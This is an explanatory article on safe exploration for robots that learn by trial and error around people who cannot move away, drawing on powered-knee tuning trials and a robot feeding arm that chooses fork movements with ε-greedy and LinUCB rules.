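# Safe exploration when a robot keeps learning by trial and error in an occupied home

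## What trial-and-error learning in an occupied home involves

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing serious harm. Researchers have worked on it for decades, mostly in simulators and laboratories, where the worst outcome is usually a broken robot. The problem is harder in an occupied home because the robot learns around people, some of whom cannot get out of its way.

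Suppose a robot arm is bolted to the power wheelchair of a woman who cannot lift her own arms because of a spinal cord injury. She sits within the robot's reach because it has to be near her to help. She asks for a pair of socks, but the drawer sticks. A straight pull on the handle has always worked before, but this time it fails, so the robot tries a harder pull with a twist to the left. No one, including the engineers who built the arm, can be sure whether the drawer will slide open or suddenly come loose and swing into her knees.

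A robot arm that learns by trial and error uses reinforcement learning (RL): it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results (for example, 1 for an open drawer and 0 for a closed one) and comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what it senses to its next action. An episode is one attempt at opening the drawer, from start to success, failure or time-out. Exploration means taking an action whose result is uncertain in order to learn from it. On-site practice is exploration by the physical robot in the home where it works.

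*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l), the probability of each possible action a at time t, given everything the robot has observed so far (o) and its instruction (l). The θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. RL adjusts θ to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], where R is the reward for action a_t in state s_t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This sum accounts for harm to the user only if someone includes that harm in R.

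A robot can hurt someone without exploring. If the arm pulls straight back because its policy rates that action highest, and the handle snaps off, that is an ordinary error caused by a wrong rating. The twist to the left is exploratory because the robot tries it despite rating another action higher or being unable to predict the result. In the simplest textbook method, the learner takes a random action with some small probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. If ε is 5% and the robot makes ten decisions a second, it takes a random action about once every two seconds. Physical robots tend to use gentler methods, such as adding a little random noise to each motion, but part of the motion is still there only to find out what it does.

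Ordinary errors and exploratory acts have different remedies. Better training before delivery reduces ordinary errors but does not remove exploratory acts. Somebody has chosen to permit those, and they stop only when the robot stops learning by trial and error. A robot with a frozen policy, one that no longer changes after delivery, makes only ordinary errors, such as mishandling a kind of drawer it has never seen.

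Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot using model-free RL, which learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their consequences, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. The remedies they review all add knowledge from outside the trial and error: a baseline policy that already behaves acceptably, a set of starting states known to be safe, an accurate model of the robot, or a human who intervenes. They judge the human labour prohibitive for complex tasks. The arm at the drawer therefore needs some safety knowledge before it starts to practise, but it is an open question whether that knowledge covers this drawer and this user.

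### Protections that depend on the person

Robots that share space with people usually rely on those people to help keep the interaction safe. Gu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a public place that signals pedestrians to move aside, while the pedestrians plan their own way around it. This works because both the robot and the pedestrians can move. Much of this arrangement fails for a user who cannot move away, meaning someone who cannot reliably retreat from the robot, push it off or stop it in time.

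| Protection | What it asks of the person | What is left for the user in the wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping back | Leave the arm's reach | Nothing, unless she can drive the chair clear in time; the arm travels with it |
| Pushing the arm away | Apply force to it | Nothing with paralysed arms, and little with weak ones |
| Pressing stop | Notice, reach the button, press it | Perhaps a head switch or a voice command, both slower than a hand on a button |
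| Heeding a warning | Hear it and act on it | She hears it and can only call for help |

The stop button, which seems the easiest protection to adapt, can help only if the robot moves slowly enough for someone to react. The order page for NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, lists a top hand speed of 8.0 metres per second. At that speed a hand crosses half a metre in about 60 milliseconds, while a healthy adult needs about 200 milliseconds to react, so nobody could press the button in time. At half a metre per second, the hand takes one second to cover the same distance. That is enough time for someone whose finger is already resting on the switch, but probably too little for someone who must first find it with her chin.

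Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that stopping and recovery strategies can become unsafe in unfamiliar conditions. A robot arm that halts while pressing someone's forearm against an armrest keeps pressing, and one that goes limp drops whatever it is holding.

Most people are also protected by swaying with a knock and by noticing when something hurts, though these protections are so ordinary that safety discussions seldom list them. A mattress or headrest can stop a person in a bed or moulded seat from swaying as a standing person would. Many people with spinal cord injuries have little or no feeling below the injury, so a burn or a trapped foot may go unreported for some time. A carer can make up for much of this, but only while in the room and watching, and many people want an assistive arm so that they don't need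 someone watching over them.

### Kinds of harm

Impact, in which the arm or something it carries strikes the user, is the harm that most people picture. Clamping contact traps a body part so that it cannot recoil, and it can injure even at low speed because the force keeps acting. 1X lists a soft polymer body, low-energy drives and covered joints without pinch points among the features of its NEO robot. The soft body and low-energy drives soften a blow, and the covers keep fingers out of the robot's joints. None of these features prevents the robot's hand from pressing a user's wrist against a wheelchair tray, so contact force must also be limited.

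A robot can injure someone without touching them if it drops what it is carrying. Tsai and colleagues use the example of a robot that must carry a hot drink past someone without spilling it on them. The robot has to manage this even if a chair blocks its planned path, the floor is slippery, or a new request arrives while it is still holding the cup. 1X takes a cruder and probably safer approach. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says that its robot NEO cannot pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This rule avoids the hazard by excluding the task, which is little loss to someone who can make their own tea.

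The robot can also leave hazards behind. A simulator restores the scene after each episode, but Tsai and colleagues point out that the physical world has no such reset, and that cancelling or switching a task does not undo what the robot already did. A robot that runs fifty learning episodes at a drawer may leave it half out at shin height, loosen its handle, or leave socks on the floor where a wheel will catch them. Someone walking can step over the socks, but the user in the wheelchair may run into them hours later, after the carer has gone home.

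Checks on the arm's own motion will miss some of this. In another of their examples, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The cord pulls the pitcher off the table, even though the arm touches nothing it should not. These scenarios are thought experiments, but Tsai and colleagues also cite 30 physical trials of a four-legged robot running CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from enforcing a correct boundary. Exploration makes this worse because it is more likely to produce situations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

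### How home robots learn in late 2026

Li and colleagues report that most models of the kind now common in general-purpose robots learn by imitation. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the actions an expert took in recorded demonstrations. Most of these models therefore do not learn by trial and error in the home. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the recordings have traditionally come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while the system logs the camera images and the robot's state. The data fit the robot well, but recording them occupies both a robot and a person, and the operator often cannot feel what the robot touches. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour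 the same cup of coffee.

Some companies collect such data in customers' homes. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (August 2026) reports that Tau Robotics offers robot cleaning in San Francisco for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. The robots are controlled remotely from Tau's headquarters. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) reports that the low price compensates customers for the use of their homes as a training ground, and that Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless they ask for its deletion. Although the data comes from homes, a person chooses the robots' movements and can also make mistakes.

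Sunday, a Californian start-up, says its wheeled robot, Memo, does not need to learn through teleoperation in the home because its data come from people doing chores in sensor gloves. The company uses trial and error on its own premises. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), which draws on an interview with Sunday's chief executive, the robots attempt new tasks on a test platform the company built, correct their mistakes and improve within minutes. Sunday credits this stage with a 99.1% success rate at folding laundry in unfamiliar places.

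*狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported on 4 December that Memo went into 20 homes it had never seen, with no extra training for any of them. It completed 121 folding sessions on 1,860 garments and needed no remote operator for 99.8% of the working time. Figure, which makes humanoids, tried something similar in September. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said that the company had rented 30 homes and was doing tasks in them without new training. These trials are the best argument yet that a home robot can do useful work without practicing on site. However, they tested only chores, and folding a shirt on a table is far less demanding for a robot than lifting a spoon to someone's mouth.

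1X comes closest to endorsing practice in the home. Its order page offers a scheduled "Expert Mode", in which a remote employee supervises the NEO robot during chores it does not know and helps it learn them. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected the robot to be in American homes at the end of 2026, with operators steering it at first. In its account of a podcast interview, NVIDIA quotes Børnich as saying that robots "have to live and learn among us", and describes 1X's training as a mix of RL, expert demonstrations and real-world data.

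In January, 1X (2026) published a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what would follow from an action. The model generates a short video of the company's humanoid robot, NEO, doing a task, and a second model works out the movements that would produce it. 1X hopes that NEO's own experience will eventually drive exploration, until the robot can "teach itself to master any task in any home". The system it described was still some way from that. It needed 11 seconds of computing to generate five seconds of video from a single starting image, so the plan would not account for a hand that moved into a drawer after that image was taken. The real robot also sometimes reached too far or not far enough when the generated video showed it succeeding. In *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model*, a company spokesperson described a more modest process in which robots send video back to a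 central model and the improved model then goes out to the fleet.

None of these companies describes RL running in a customer's home. There also appears to be no published study of RL in the home of a user who cannot move away. In the closest work, *Assistax* (2025) trains simulated robots to scratch an itch, wipe an arm with a sponge and lift a weak arm with a hook. The person is also simulated, with tremors, weak joints and a limited range of motion. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a physical arm that learns to hand a stationery organizer to a seated participant and to bend its path around an obstacle. This was done in an experiment, and the researchers told the system roughly where the obstacle was. Any conclusion about homes therefore has to be drawn from similar cases, and it matters a great deal how similar each one is.

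### Three positions

The strictest position is that the robot should not practice in the home at all. The company trains it elsewhere, delivers it with a frozen policy and sends updates. Sunday's 20 homes are evidence for this approach. Whether it serves the user in the wheelchair depends on how much worse a robot performs when it cannot adapt to her drawer and her body. The robot she lives with is also less constant than it seems, because every update changes its policy overnight.

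Other approaches allow practice within enforced limits. The learner might keep a separate measure of harm below a threshold, a second program might check each action before the arm moves, or fixed boundaries might constrain the arm whatever the policy commands. Safety then depends on the limits and on whether they were set with the resident in mind. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recent method for safer RL on physical robots, requires engineers to define the safe region by hand, and its controller for returning the robot from danger does not always succeed. Its stated benefits are less hardware damage and cheaper experiments. An occasional failed recovery may be acceptable in a laboratory, where it might break a gripper, but it is more serious in a home, where the arm could injure someone.

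The remaining option is to let the robot practice only when the user is away. If it can reliably tell that she has gone, it can't hit or clamp her while practicing, but the half-open drawer will still be there when she returns. This option is also of little use to someone who spends most of the day in bed, or for a robot whose task is to touch its user. European machinery law may narrow the choice among the three options. A robot that its user wears can only practice on her or not practice at all.

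## A powered knee that learns while a person is wearing it

A person wearing a motorised artificial knee cannot step away from it, and they may fall if it bends too early under their weight. Researchers have let RL adjust such knees while people walked on them, which makes this the closest tested case to the robot arm on the wheelchair.

A powered knee has to suit its wearer's size and way of walking, so a prosthetist normally watches the person walk and changes the settings by hand. One approach to fitting a powered knee and ankle required changing 24 of the 140 settings for each user, which took up to five hours. In *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL could adjust the settings in minutes. They used the Power Knee, a commercial prosthesis supplied by its maker, the Icelandic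 company Össur, where two of the six authors work.

### Four settings, changed every six strides

Össur's software moves the joint from moment to moment, and the learner can change only the four settings that Össur offers to prosthetists. These control the knee's angle at the start of stance (when the foot is on the ground), how far it bends in stance, how it begins to swing, and how far it bends in the swing. Each setting ranges from 0 to 1. A laptop wired to the knee runs the policy.

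The policy acts once every six gait cycles, a gait cycle being the time from one heel strike to the next by the same foot. The laptop averages the knee's motion over the latest four cycles, finds the largest and smallest angles in stance and in swing, and compares each with a target. From these four errors the policy chooses a change to each setting. No change can exceed 0.15 in either direction, and a setting that would leave the 0-to-1 range stops at its edge:

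new setting = clip(old setting + change, 0, 1)

Suppose the setting for bend in the swing is at 0.90 and the policy asks for the largest possible increase. The sum is 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05, so the laptop sets it to 1.00. Suppose the policy also lowers another setting from 0.40 to 0.25, raises another from 0.55 to 0.60 and leaves the last one at 0.30. The person walks on with the new settings, and the laptop calculates the reward:

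r = −(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²) − 0.3(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²)

Each a is a change that the policy outputs. Each x is the error in one angle after the change, divided by half the width of a range the researchers considered safe for walking. For the peak bend in the swing, that range is 40 to 80 degrees. If the target is 63 degrees and the knee now reaches 58, the error is −5/20 = −0.25. If the peak bend in stance is 14.6 degrees against a target of 12, in a range of 4 to 30, the error is 2.6/13 = 0.2. With the other two angles on target, the errors subtract 0.1025 from the reward and the changes subtract 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 0.014, for a total reward of about −0.117. The reward would be zero if every angle matched its target and no further change was needed.

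### Who did the exploring

Before the main trials, a non-disabled 30-year-old man walked on a treadmill at 0.8 metres per second while the program made 150 random changes to the settings. Liu and colleagues used these data to train a starting policy. They then tried it on three other non-disabled men, who wore the knee on an L-shaped adapter and walked at their own pace along a five-metre walkway. An overhead harness would catch them if they fell. The university's ethics board approved the study, and all the participants gave written consent.

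Each trial began with random settings. It succeeded if, within ten minutes of walking, the knee came close to all four target angles in at least four of the last five adjustments. One man did a second trial with different targets.

| Participant | Adjustments needed | Walking time | Did the policy itself change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 21 | 8 | 1.7 minutes | No |
| Man aged 30 | 10 | 2.3 minutes | No |
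| Same man, other targets | 8 | 1.7 minutes | No |
| Man aged 33 | 18 | 4.2 minutes | Once, after 12 adjustments |

All four trials succeeded, and the average errors in the four angles fell by between 64% and 90%. The last column of the table matters more for safe exploration, because it shows that three of the trials ended before the program was due to retrain the policy, which it did after every 12 adjustments. In those trials the policy stayed fixed while the men walked, and it always chose the adjustment it rated highest. Nearly all of the deliberate exploration had happened earlier, on the treadmill, while a different person was wearing the knee.

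The policy learned from its current wearer only in the fourth trial. After retraining, its predictions of future reward were 47% more accurate for that man, but this figure is based on six adjustments. The study is therefore good evidence that one person's exploration can spare others most of theirs, but much weaker evidence about whether exploring on each new user is safe.

The 30-year-old stumbled in both of his trials, at the second adjustment in one and the third in the other. His gait recovered by the next adjustment each time. Nobody fell, and the harness never had to catch anyone. Liu and colleagues take the recoveries as a sign that the tuner can cope with stumbles. The adjustments may have contributed to the stumbles, since both happened early, when the knee was still poorly fitted. Two stumbles are too few to tell.

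The reward has no term for stumbling, so a stumble counts only through the knee angles it disturbs. The worse of the two stumbles, a near-fall, pushed the peak stance angle about 14 degrees off target, for a penalty of (14/13)², or about 1.16. The penalty was nearly the same at the start of one trial, (21/20)² or about 1.10, when the knee's swing was 21 degrees off target only because nobody had fitted it yet.

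The knee could also score well when something was wrong. With the second set of targets, the knee bent less as the leg swung forward, and the man's stride became noticeably less regular even though the knee hit its targets. Liu and colleagues suggest that he may have felt his toes passing too close to the floor.

### What the constraint in PICE constrains

The learning method, policy iteration with constraint embedded (PICE), uses a constraint to keep the learner's estimate of future cost mathematically well formed. The name is easy to misread because constrained RL in safety research usually means keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit, and PICE has no measure of harm.

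PICE uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. It estimates the total future cost of an adjustment as zᵀHz, where z lists the four errors and the four changes, and H is an 8-by-8 matrix fitted to the walking data. The true cost cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares, but an estimate fitted to a small amount of noisy data can be, which leads the policy to make bad adjustments. For example, if the estimated cost of a change a were −2a², the policy would always choose the largest change allowed, even if the knee already fitted the wearer well.

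PICE prevents this by requiring H to be positive semidefinite, so zᵀHz is at least zero for every z. It also caps the overall size of the fitted numbers. The search for the best adjustment then has no false low points where the computer could get stuck. This probably makes erratic adjustments rarer, which helps the wearer indirectly. But satisfying the constraint does not guarantee that the wearer stays upright.

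Other parts of the set-up protected the men. The small adjustments gave them a little time to adapt, although a setting can cross its whole range in seven adjustments, or about a minute and a half at the pace of these trials. The fixed range matters more, because it limits where the settings can end up. Four settings have only 16 combinations of extremes, few enough for a manufacturer to try every one on a test walker. Finding the extremes safe would not prove that everything between them is safe, but it would be a good start. Össur's controller handled each individual step, and the harness was there in case all of this failed.

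### Earlier trials with amputees

None of the men in the 2026 study had lost a leg, so the evidence from amputees comes from other work. In January 2019, NC State's *Reinforcement Learning Expedites 'Tuning' of Robotic Prosthetics* announced the first system to tune a robotic prosthesis by reinforcement learning alone. The system adjusted 12 settings on a powered knee, starting from random values. One amputee and one able-bodied person tried it on a treadmill, and it reached the target motion after an average of 300 gait cycles, or about ten minutes.

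In ASU's *Reinforcement learning steps robotic prosthetics forward*, Jennie Si, who developed the algorithm, called the task a "co-adaptation problem" because the wearer affects the knee while it learns. Her co-author Helen Huang, who also worked on the 2026 study, hoped that people could eventually keep tuning their knees outside the clinic, but cautioned that this would need more safety testing because "errors in control might lead to stumbling and falls".

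A year later, Li, Wen and colleagues (2020) tested PICE on two amputees and two able-bodied men in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*. Their learner set the stiffness, damping and resting angle of a laboratory knee in each of four phases of the stride, again 12 numbers. This gave it more influence over the joint than the learner in the Power Knee, and the researchers added an explicit safety bound. If the knee's peak angle in any phase strayed more than 12 degrees from its target, the system went back to the initial settings. An experimenter had already checked that the person could walk with those settings without the handrail, either by watching them or by asking.

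One of the amputees, a 59-year-old man, started with a policy trained on an able-bodied man. In the part of the stride just after the foot lands, the policy made the error grow until it hit the bound. The system restored the initial settings, but the error grew again. Three rounds of retraining fixed the policy, and the trial lasted 72 adjustments, or about nine minutes of walking. The other amputee started with a policy trained on his own earlier data and needed only 28 adjustments.

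The bound limited the size of each error the bad policy made, but the man still had to walk through every one. His trial is also a reason for caution about the 2026 result, in which one man's data worked well for three others, all young, male and able-bodied. Liu and colleagues say that such transfer may not hold across a broader population.

NC State's *How Modified Robotic Prosthetics Could Help Address Hip, Back Problems for Amputees* (2025) describes a more recent version of the knee that also tracks the wearer's hip movement. In tests with two amputees and three non-disabled people, tuning took no more than 3.5 minutes, and hip range of motion improved in all five. Tracking the hip makes the system more likely to detect when the wearer is compensating for a bad setting, but it still has no direct measure of pain or fear.

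### When the learner controls more

Learning while a person wore the device went worse in a University of Michigan study, *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (Le, Posh and colleagues, 2026). Three men who had lost a leg above the knee wore a prosthesis with a powered knee and ankle. The learner adjusted the stiffness, damping and resting angle of both joints throughout stance. Each of these six quantities followed a curve with four adjustable numbers, so the learner controlled 24 numbers in total.

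For comparison with their own method, Le and colleagues first let an RL algorithm learn directly on the wearers. It started from a standard controller based on able-bodied walking and retrained after each episode of seven strides, with 50 episodes planned per person. Episode scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. One man's score fell from −6.2 to −10.2. Another's fell from −4.7 to −6.5 and then partly recovered. The third man's fell from −11.1 to −14.5 by episode 35, when the researchers ended the session because he reported discomfort.

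This result is more worrying because the third man felt discomfort despite two precautions. The learner added no random noise to its actions during these sessions, so the trouble came from retraining on too little data rather than from random trials. The prosthesis also limited its torques to values that were safe for the hardware.

Le and colleagues conclude that the exploration should happen in a simulator. They recorded each man walking for three minutes, then replayed his hip motion and the forces from the ground while a simulated knee and ankle learned over 5,000 to 9,000 episodes. On the real prosthesis, the best of the resulting controllers scored 42% to 59% better than the standard one. Performance collapsed for long stretches of the simulated training, which the men never had to walk through in full. Each man did walk on 25 controllers, including some the researchers chose from those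 stretches to check the simulator's predictions. In clinical use, a patient would try only the top few.

The Michigan learner had more values to adjust than the Power Knee, used a different algorithm, and had no earlier data to start from, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each factor contributed to the difference in results. Michigan's 24 values have nearly 17 million combinations of extremes, too many to test on a person, while the Power Knee's have 16. Li and colleagues managed to tune 12 values with amputees, given good starting data and a reset.

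The Power Knee team's next step also gives the learning system less control. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Towards Efficient Personalization of Computerized Lower Limb Prostheses Via Reinforcement Learning*, NC State is enrolling an estimated 24 amputees in a trial where the RL system helps a clinician choose the settings. The clinician can reject a recommendation that looks wrong, a protection that a robot practising alone in a home would lack.

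### From a knee to an arm

In *Recent Advances in Sensor-Based Upper-Limb and Hand Exoskeletons for Post-Stroke Rehabilitation*, Borboni, Verzeletti and colleagues (2026) reviewed 219 studies of powered devices that people wear on the arm or hand after a stroke. They found that RL is still rare in these devices and that most examples are in devices for the legs. They name safe exploration near vulnerable joints as one of the barriers. In the near term, they think RL should adjust how much help the device gives rather than command the joints directly, with a certified controller underneath that keeps the movement stable. The Power Knee study was set up in essentially this way.

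The underlying controller also has to suit the person. Borboni and colleagues warn that a controller that forces the arm along a planned path can push hard against a spastic limb that does not follow, and may injure it. An impedance controller yields instead, because it makes a joint behave like a spring and damper. But RL can undermine this if it is free to choose the stiffness and damping. *Variable Impedance Control for Force Tracking in Multi-Mode Robotic Back Massage* warns that a learner might choose negative damping, which adds energy to a movement instead of absorbing it, and that the resulting vibration could injure a patient's ribs or spine. Le and colleagues penalized negative damping in their reward, yet one man's best controller still had slightly negative damping at the ankle as his toes left the ground. A fixed limit, like the ones on the Power Knee's settings, would rule out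 negative damping, while a penalty only discourages it.

Learning a whole movement policy for a home arm is a much larger problem than learning to adjust the knee. In the Power Knee trials, the policy chose four numbers about every 13 seconds. An arm with seven joints that makes ten decisions a second would choose about 900 numbers in the same time. The arm's mistakes are also more varied than those of the knee, which can only bend and straighten. A safe range for one joint does little to determine where the hand will be when all seven move together.

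The harness is just as hard to replace. It works because the main danger is a fall, which a strap can stop whatever the cause. A strap cannot protect a woman in a wheelchair from an arm that presses her wrist against the tray. The reset that Li and colleagues used is also less useful at home. Restoring the old settings makes a knee's next stride normal again, but it does not lift an arm off her wrist or put the drawer back on its rails.

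The people in the knee trials could not get away from the knee in the middle of a stride, but if they stopped walking, it had no more strides to learn from. The third man in Michigan felt that something was wrong and told a researcher, who ended the session. The woman in the wheelchair may not feel an injury, and she can't end an episode by keeping still, because the arm moves even when she doesn't.

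The trials also include few people as vulnerable as she is. The new NC State trial requires participants to be able to walk for more than four minutes without other aids, and it excludes anyone with a significant additional condition such as a stroke. Borboni and colleagues note that trials of arm devices similarly leave out the most severely impaired long-term patients, who need help most. These rules are sensible for an early trial, but they mean the safety record comes from people who could catch themselves if they stumbled, speak up and stop.

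The idea of confining exploration to a few bounded settings does carry over to the home. Engineers could give the arm a fixed routine for opening drawers and let RL adjust only the height of the grip and the speed and strength of the pull. They could test the extremes of each setting beforehand, with someone sitting where the user sits, and keep each adjustment small. The arm could then learn that the user's drawer needs a firmer pull than most, but it couldn't learn that the drawer needs a twist to the left unless an engineer had made twisting one of the settings.

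## A feeding arm that learns which way to pick up food

The Power Knee's learner could set four numbers anywhere within a range. Engineers can restrict a learner further by giving it a short list of ready-made movements and letting it learn only which one to use. In *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Gordon, Meng and colleagues (2019) did this with a robot arm that picks up food with a fork for people who cannot feed themselves. Many of these people also cannot push the arm away, and a meal may keep them within its reach for half an hour.

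### Six movements and one result at a time

The arm can hold the fork with the handle upright, with the tines upright, or tilted so that soft food does not slide off. In each of these three positions it can line the tines up with the long side of the food or turn them across it, which gives six movements, all aimed at the centre of the food. A baby carrot needs the tines across it, and a banana slice needs the tilted fork.

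Choosing among the six movements is a contextual bandit problem, a simple kind of RL in which each episode is a single decision. The robot sees the food, chooses one movement and learns only whether that movement worked. The loss is 0 if the food stays on the fork and 1 if it does not. If an upright fork drops a banana slice, the robot does not learn whether the tilted fork would have held it.

Gordon and colleagues measure the cost of learning as regret, the number of misses beyond those the best possible policy would have had:

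R_T = Σ c_t(movement chosen) − Σ c_t(movement of the best policy)

Here c_t is the loss on attempt t, and both sums run over all T attempts. The loss counts only missed bites, not anything else that could go wrong at a meal. If the robot misses 12 of 60 bites and the best policy would have missed 5, the regret is 7.

### Why more training did not fix bananas

The robot starts with a neural network called SPANet, which predicts from a picture how likely each fork movement is to work. Collecting its training data took about 81 hours of supervision. SPANet works well on many foods that weren't in that data, probably because they need much the same movement as foods that were. But when Gordon and colleagues left bananas out of the data, SPANet did worse on banana slices than choosing among the six movements at random.

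They then varied the number of other foods and attempts in the training data. More data did not noticeably help with unfamiliar foods in general, and it worsened the results for bananas. They suspect that the network fitted the training foods too closely. Few of those foods favour the tilted fork, so extra attempts on them would mostly reinforce the wrong choice for a banana.

Adding bananas to the training data would solve the problem for bananas but not for the next odd food, and a typical grocery shop stocks more than 40,000 products. Even two banana slices that look alike may need different movements if one is riper. These are reasons to let the arm keep learning after delivery, which requires some rule for when to try a movement other than the one that looks best.

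### Two rules for exploring

The ε-greedy rule is the random method described earlier for the arm at the drawer. With K movements to choose from, it assigns these chances:

highest-rated movement: (1 − ε) + ε/K

each other movement: ε/K

Gordon and colleagues used ε = 0.1 with six movements. Each lower-rated movement then has a chance of 0.1/6, or about 1.7%, and the highest-rated one has a chance of 90% + 1.7%, or about 91.7%. Together, the five lower-rated movements account for about 8.3% of attempts. This share stays the same unless someone lowers ε, so even after a year of picking up bananas, the robot would still use a fork movement it rates as worse about once every twelve bites.

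The other rule, LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound), contains no randomness. It gives each movement credit for being uncertain. In the dissertation *Tractably Adaptable Food Manipulation for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Gordon (2023) writes the rule as a lower bound on the loss:

bound(a) = θ_aᵀφ(x) − α √(φ(x)ᵀ A_a⁻¹ φ(x))

φ(x) is a list of 2,048 numbers that SPANet computes from the picture x, and θ_a is a list of weights for movement a, so the first term is the predicted chance of a miss. The second term is a margin of doubt. The matrix A_a summarizes the pictures of food on which the robot has already tried movement a, and the margin is wide when the new food looks unlike them. The number α sets how much doubt counts. The robot takes the movement with the lowest bound.

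Suppose the predicted miss rate is 0.40 for the upright fork, with a margin of 0.01, and 0.45 for the tilted fork, with a margin of 0.10. The tilted fork's margin is larger because the robot has tried only the upright fork on this food. Subtracting the margins gives lower bounds of 0.39 and 0.35, so LinUCB tries the tilted fork. ε-greedy would use the upright fork more than nine times in ten.

LinUCB automatically explores less as it gathers data. If the food looks the same each time, n attempts with a movement bring the square root below 1/√n. With α = 0.01, the value used on the real robot, the margin is under 0.01 after a single attempt, and from then on the choice of movement depends mostly on the results of earlier attempts. LinUCB also has the better worst-case guarantee, with regret that grows in proportion to √T instead of T^(2/3). Over 1,000 bites, these terms are about 32 and 100,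 before multiplying by constants. The constants include the number of features, 2,048, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for a single meal.

### What happened on the robot

For each attempt, the researchers put one piece of food in the middle of a plate on a non-slip mat. An attempt succeeded if the food stayed on the fork for five seconds after leaving the plate, and someone recorded the result by hand. The researchers don't describe feeding anyone. They discarded any attempt in which fewer than two of the fork's four tines touched the food, because the camera or the motion planning was at fault, but a person being fed would have counted those attempts as failures.

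The first experiment used apple, banana and grape, none of which were in SPANet's training data. The weights θ all started at zero, and the robot went through the three foods 20 times, for 60 attempts. Gordon and colleagues compared ε-greedy, LinUCB and a purely greedy learner, which never explores deliberately (ε = 0). Each learner settled on the best movements within about 10 failures per food, which is an upper limit because each had only 10 to 15 failures across all three foods.

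The greedy learner settled fastest. It never explores on purpose, but its overly optimistic starting estimates lead it to try different movements anyway. Its weights start at zero, so it predicts zero loss for every movement, which amounts to predicting success. When a movement fails, its predicted loss rises above zero and the untried movements look better, so the learner works through them until one succeeds.

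In the second experiment, the starting weights came from earlier attempts on other foods, about 8,000 for the banana test and about 3,000 for the carrot test. The greedy learner did poorly, ε-greedy varied widely between runs, and LinUCB had the fewest failures. Pre-training had replaced the optimistic starting estimates with ones that favoured the wrong movements. A few misses barely shift an estimate based on thousands of attempts, so the greedy learner kept returning to movements that had worked on other foods. LinUCB could take into account that a banana slice looked unfamiliar. A robot delivered to a home would resemble this second experiment, since no company would ship an arm that knows nothing about food. Leaving out deliberate exploration would therefore cause more failures in a home than the first experiment suggests.

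### What a missed bite can cost

This is about as mild as exploration by a physical robot gets. The learner decides only what the fork does at the plate. Engineers designed all six options, and the robot had already tried them thousands of times while collecting SPANet's data. A bad choice usually leaves the banana on the plate. This kind of exploration only repeats known movements, whereas a learner that could shape the movement itself might produce one that nobody had seen.

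But repeated attempts also carry some risk. Suppose one attempt in a thousand drops something hot on the user. Ten extra attempts would then add about a 1% chance of a burn for every new food. The fork also has to push hard enough to pierce a carrot, so each movement needs a force limit in case a hand is resting on the plate.

The scoring rule also misses problems that appear after the fork has picked up the food. *Towards General Single-Utensil Food Acquisition with Human-Informed Actions*, by Gordon, Nanavati and colleagues, stresses that how the fork picks up a piece of food affects how easily the person can take it off. Food that stays on the fork for five seconds counts as a success even if it falls in the sixth, when the fork may be over the user's lap. The learner could therefore come to favour a movement that regularly drops food late. The Power Knee's reward had a similar gap for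 stumbles.

Repeated failure also takes time. Gordon reports that the arm needed about 90 seconds per attempt in a study with users, so ten failures on a new food would add 15 minutes to a meal. Someone who could pick up a slice by hand would give up on the robot long before then. Gordon and colleagues concede that so many failures may be unacceptable in one meal, but argue that the user goes through them only once per food and benefits for the life of the system.

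In the study with users, the robot fed apple, strawberry and cantaloupe to ten people with mobility impairments in a laboratory. The researchers planted errors to see how people would react; the robot was not learning. On average, the participants said they would tolerate failed pick-ups about 30% of the time and errors in bringing food to the mouth about 25% of the time. One man liked that the robot "tried something new every time". Those with the most severe impairments accepted the most failures. They may have had the most to gain from a robot, so their patience is little evidence of how safe the failures are.

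The robot in that study had protections that a robot learning in a home would also need. It slowed down near the face, treated a box around the face as an obstacle and stopped if the fork touched anything on the way to the face. An operator sat beside the robot throughout, ready to stop it.

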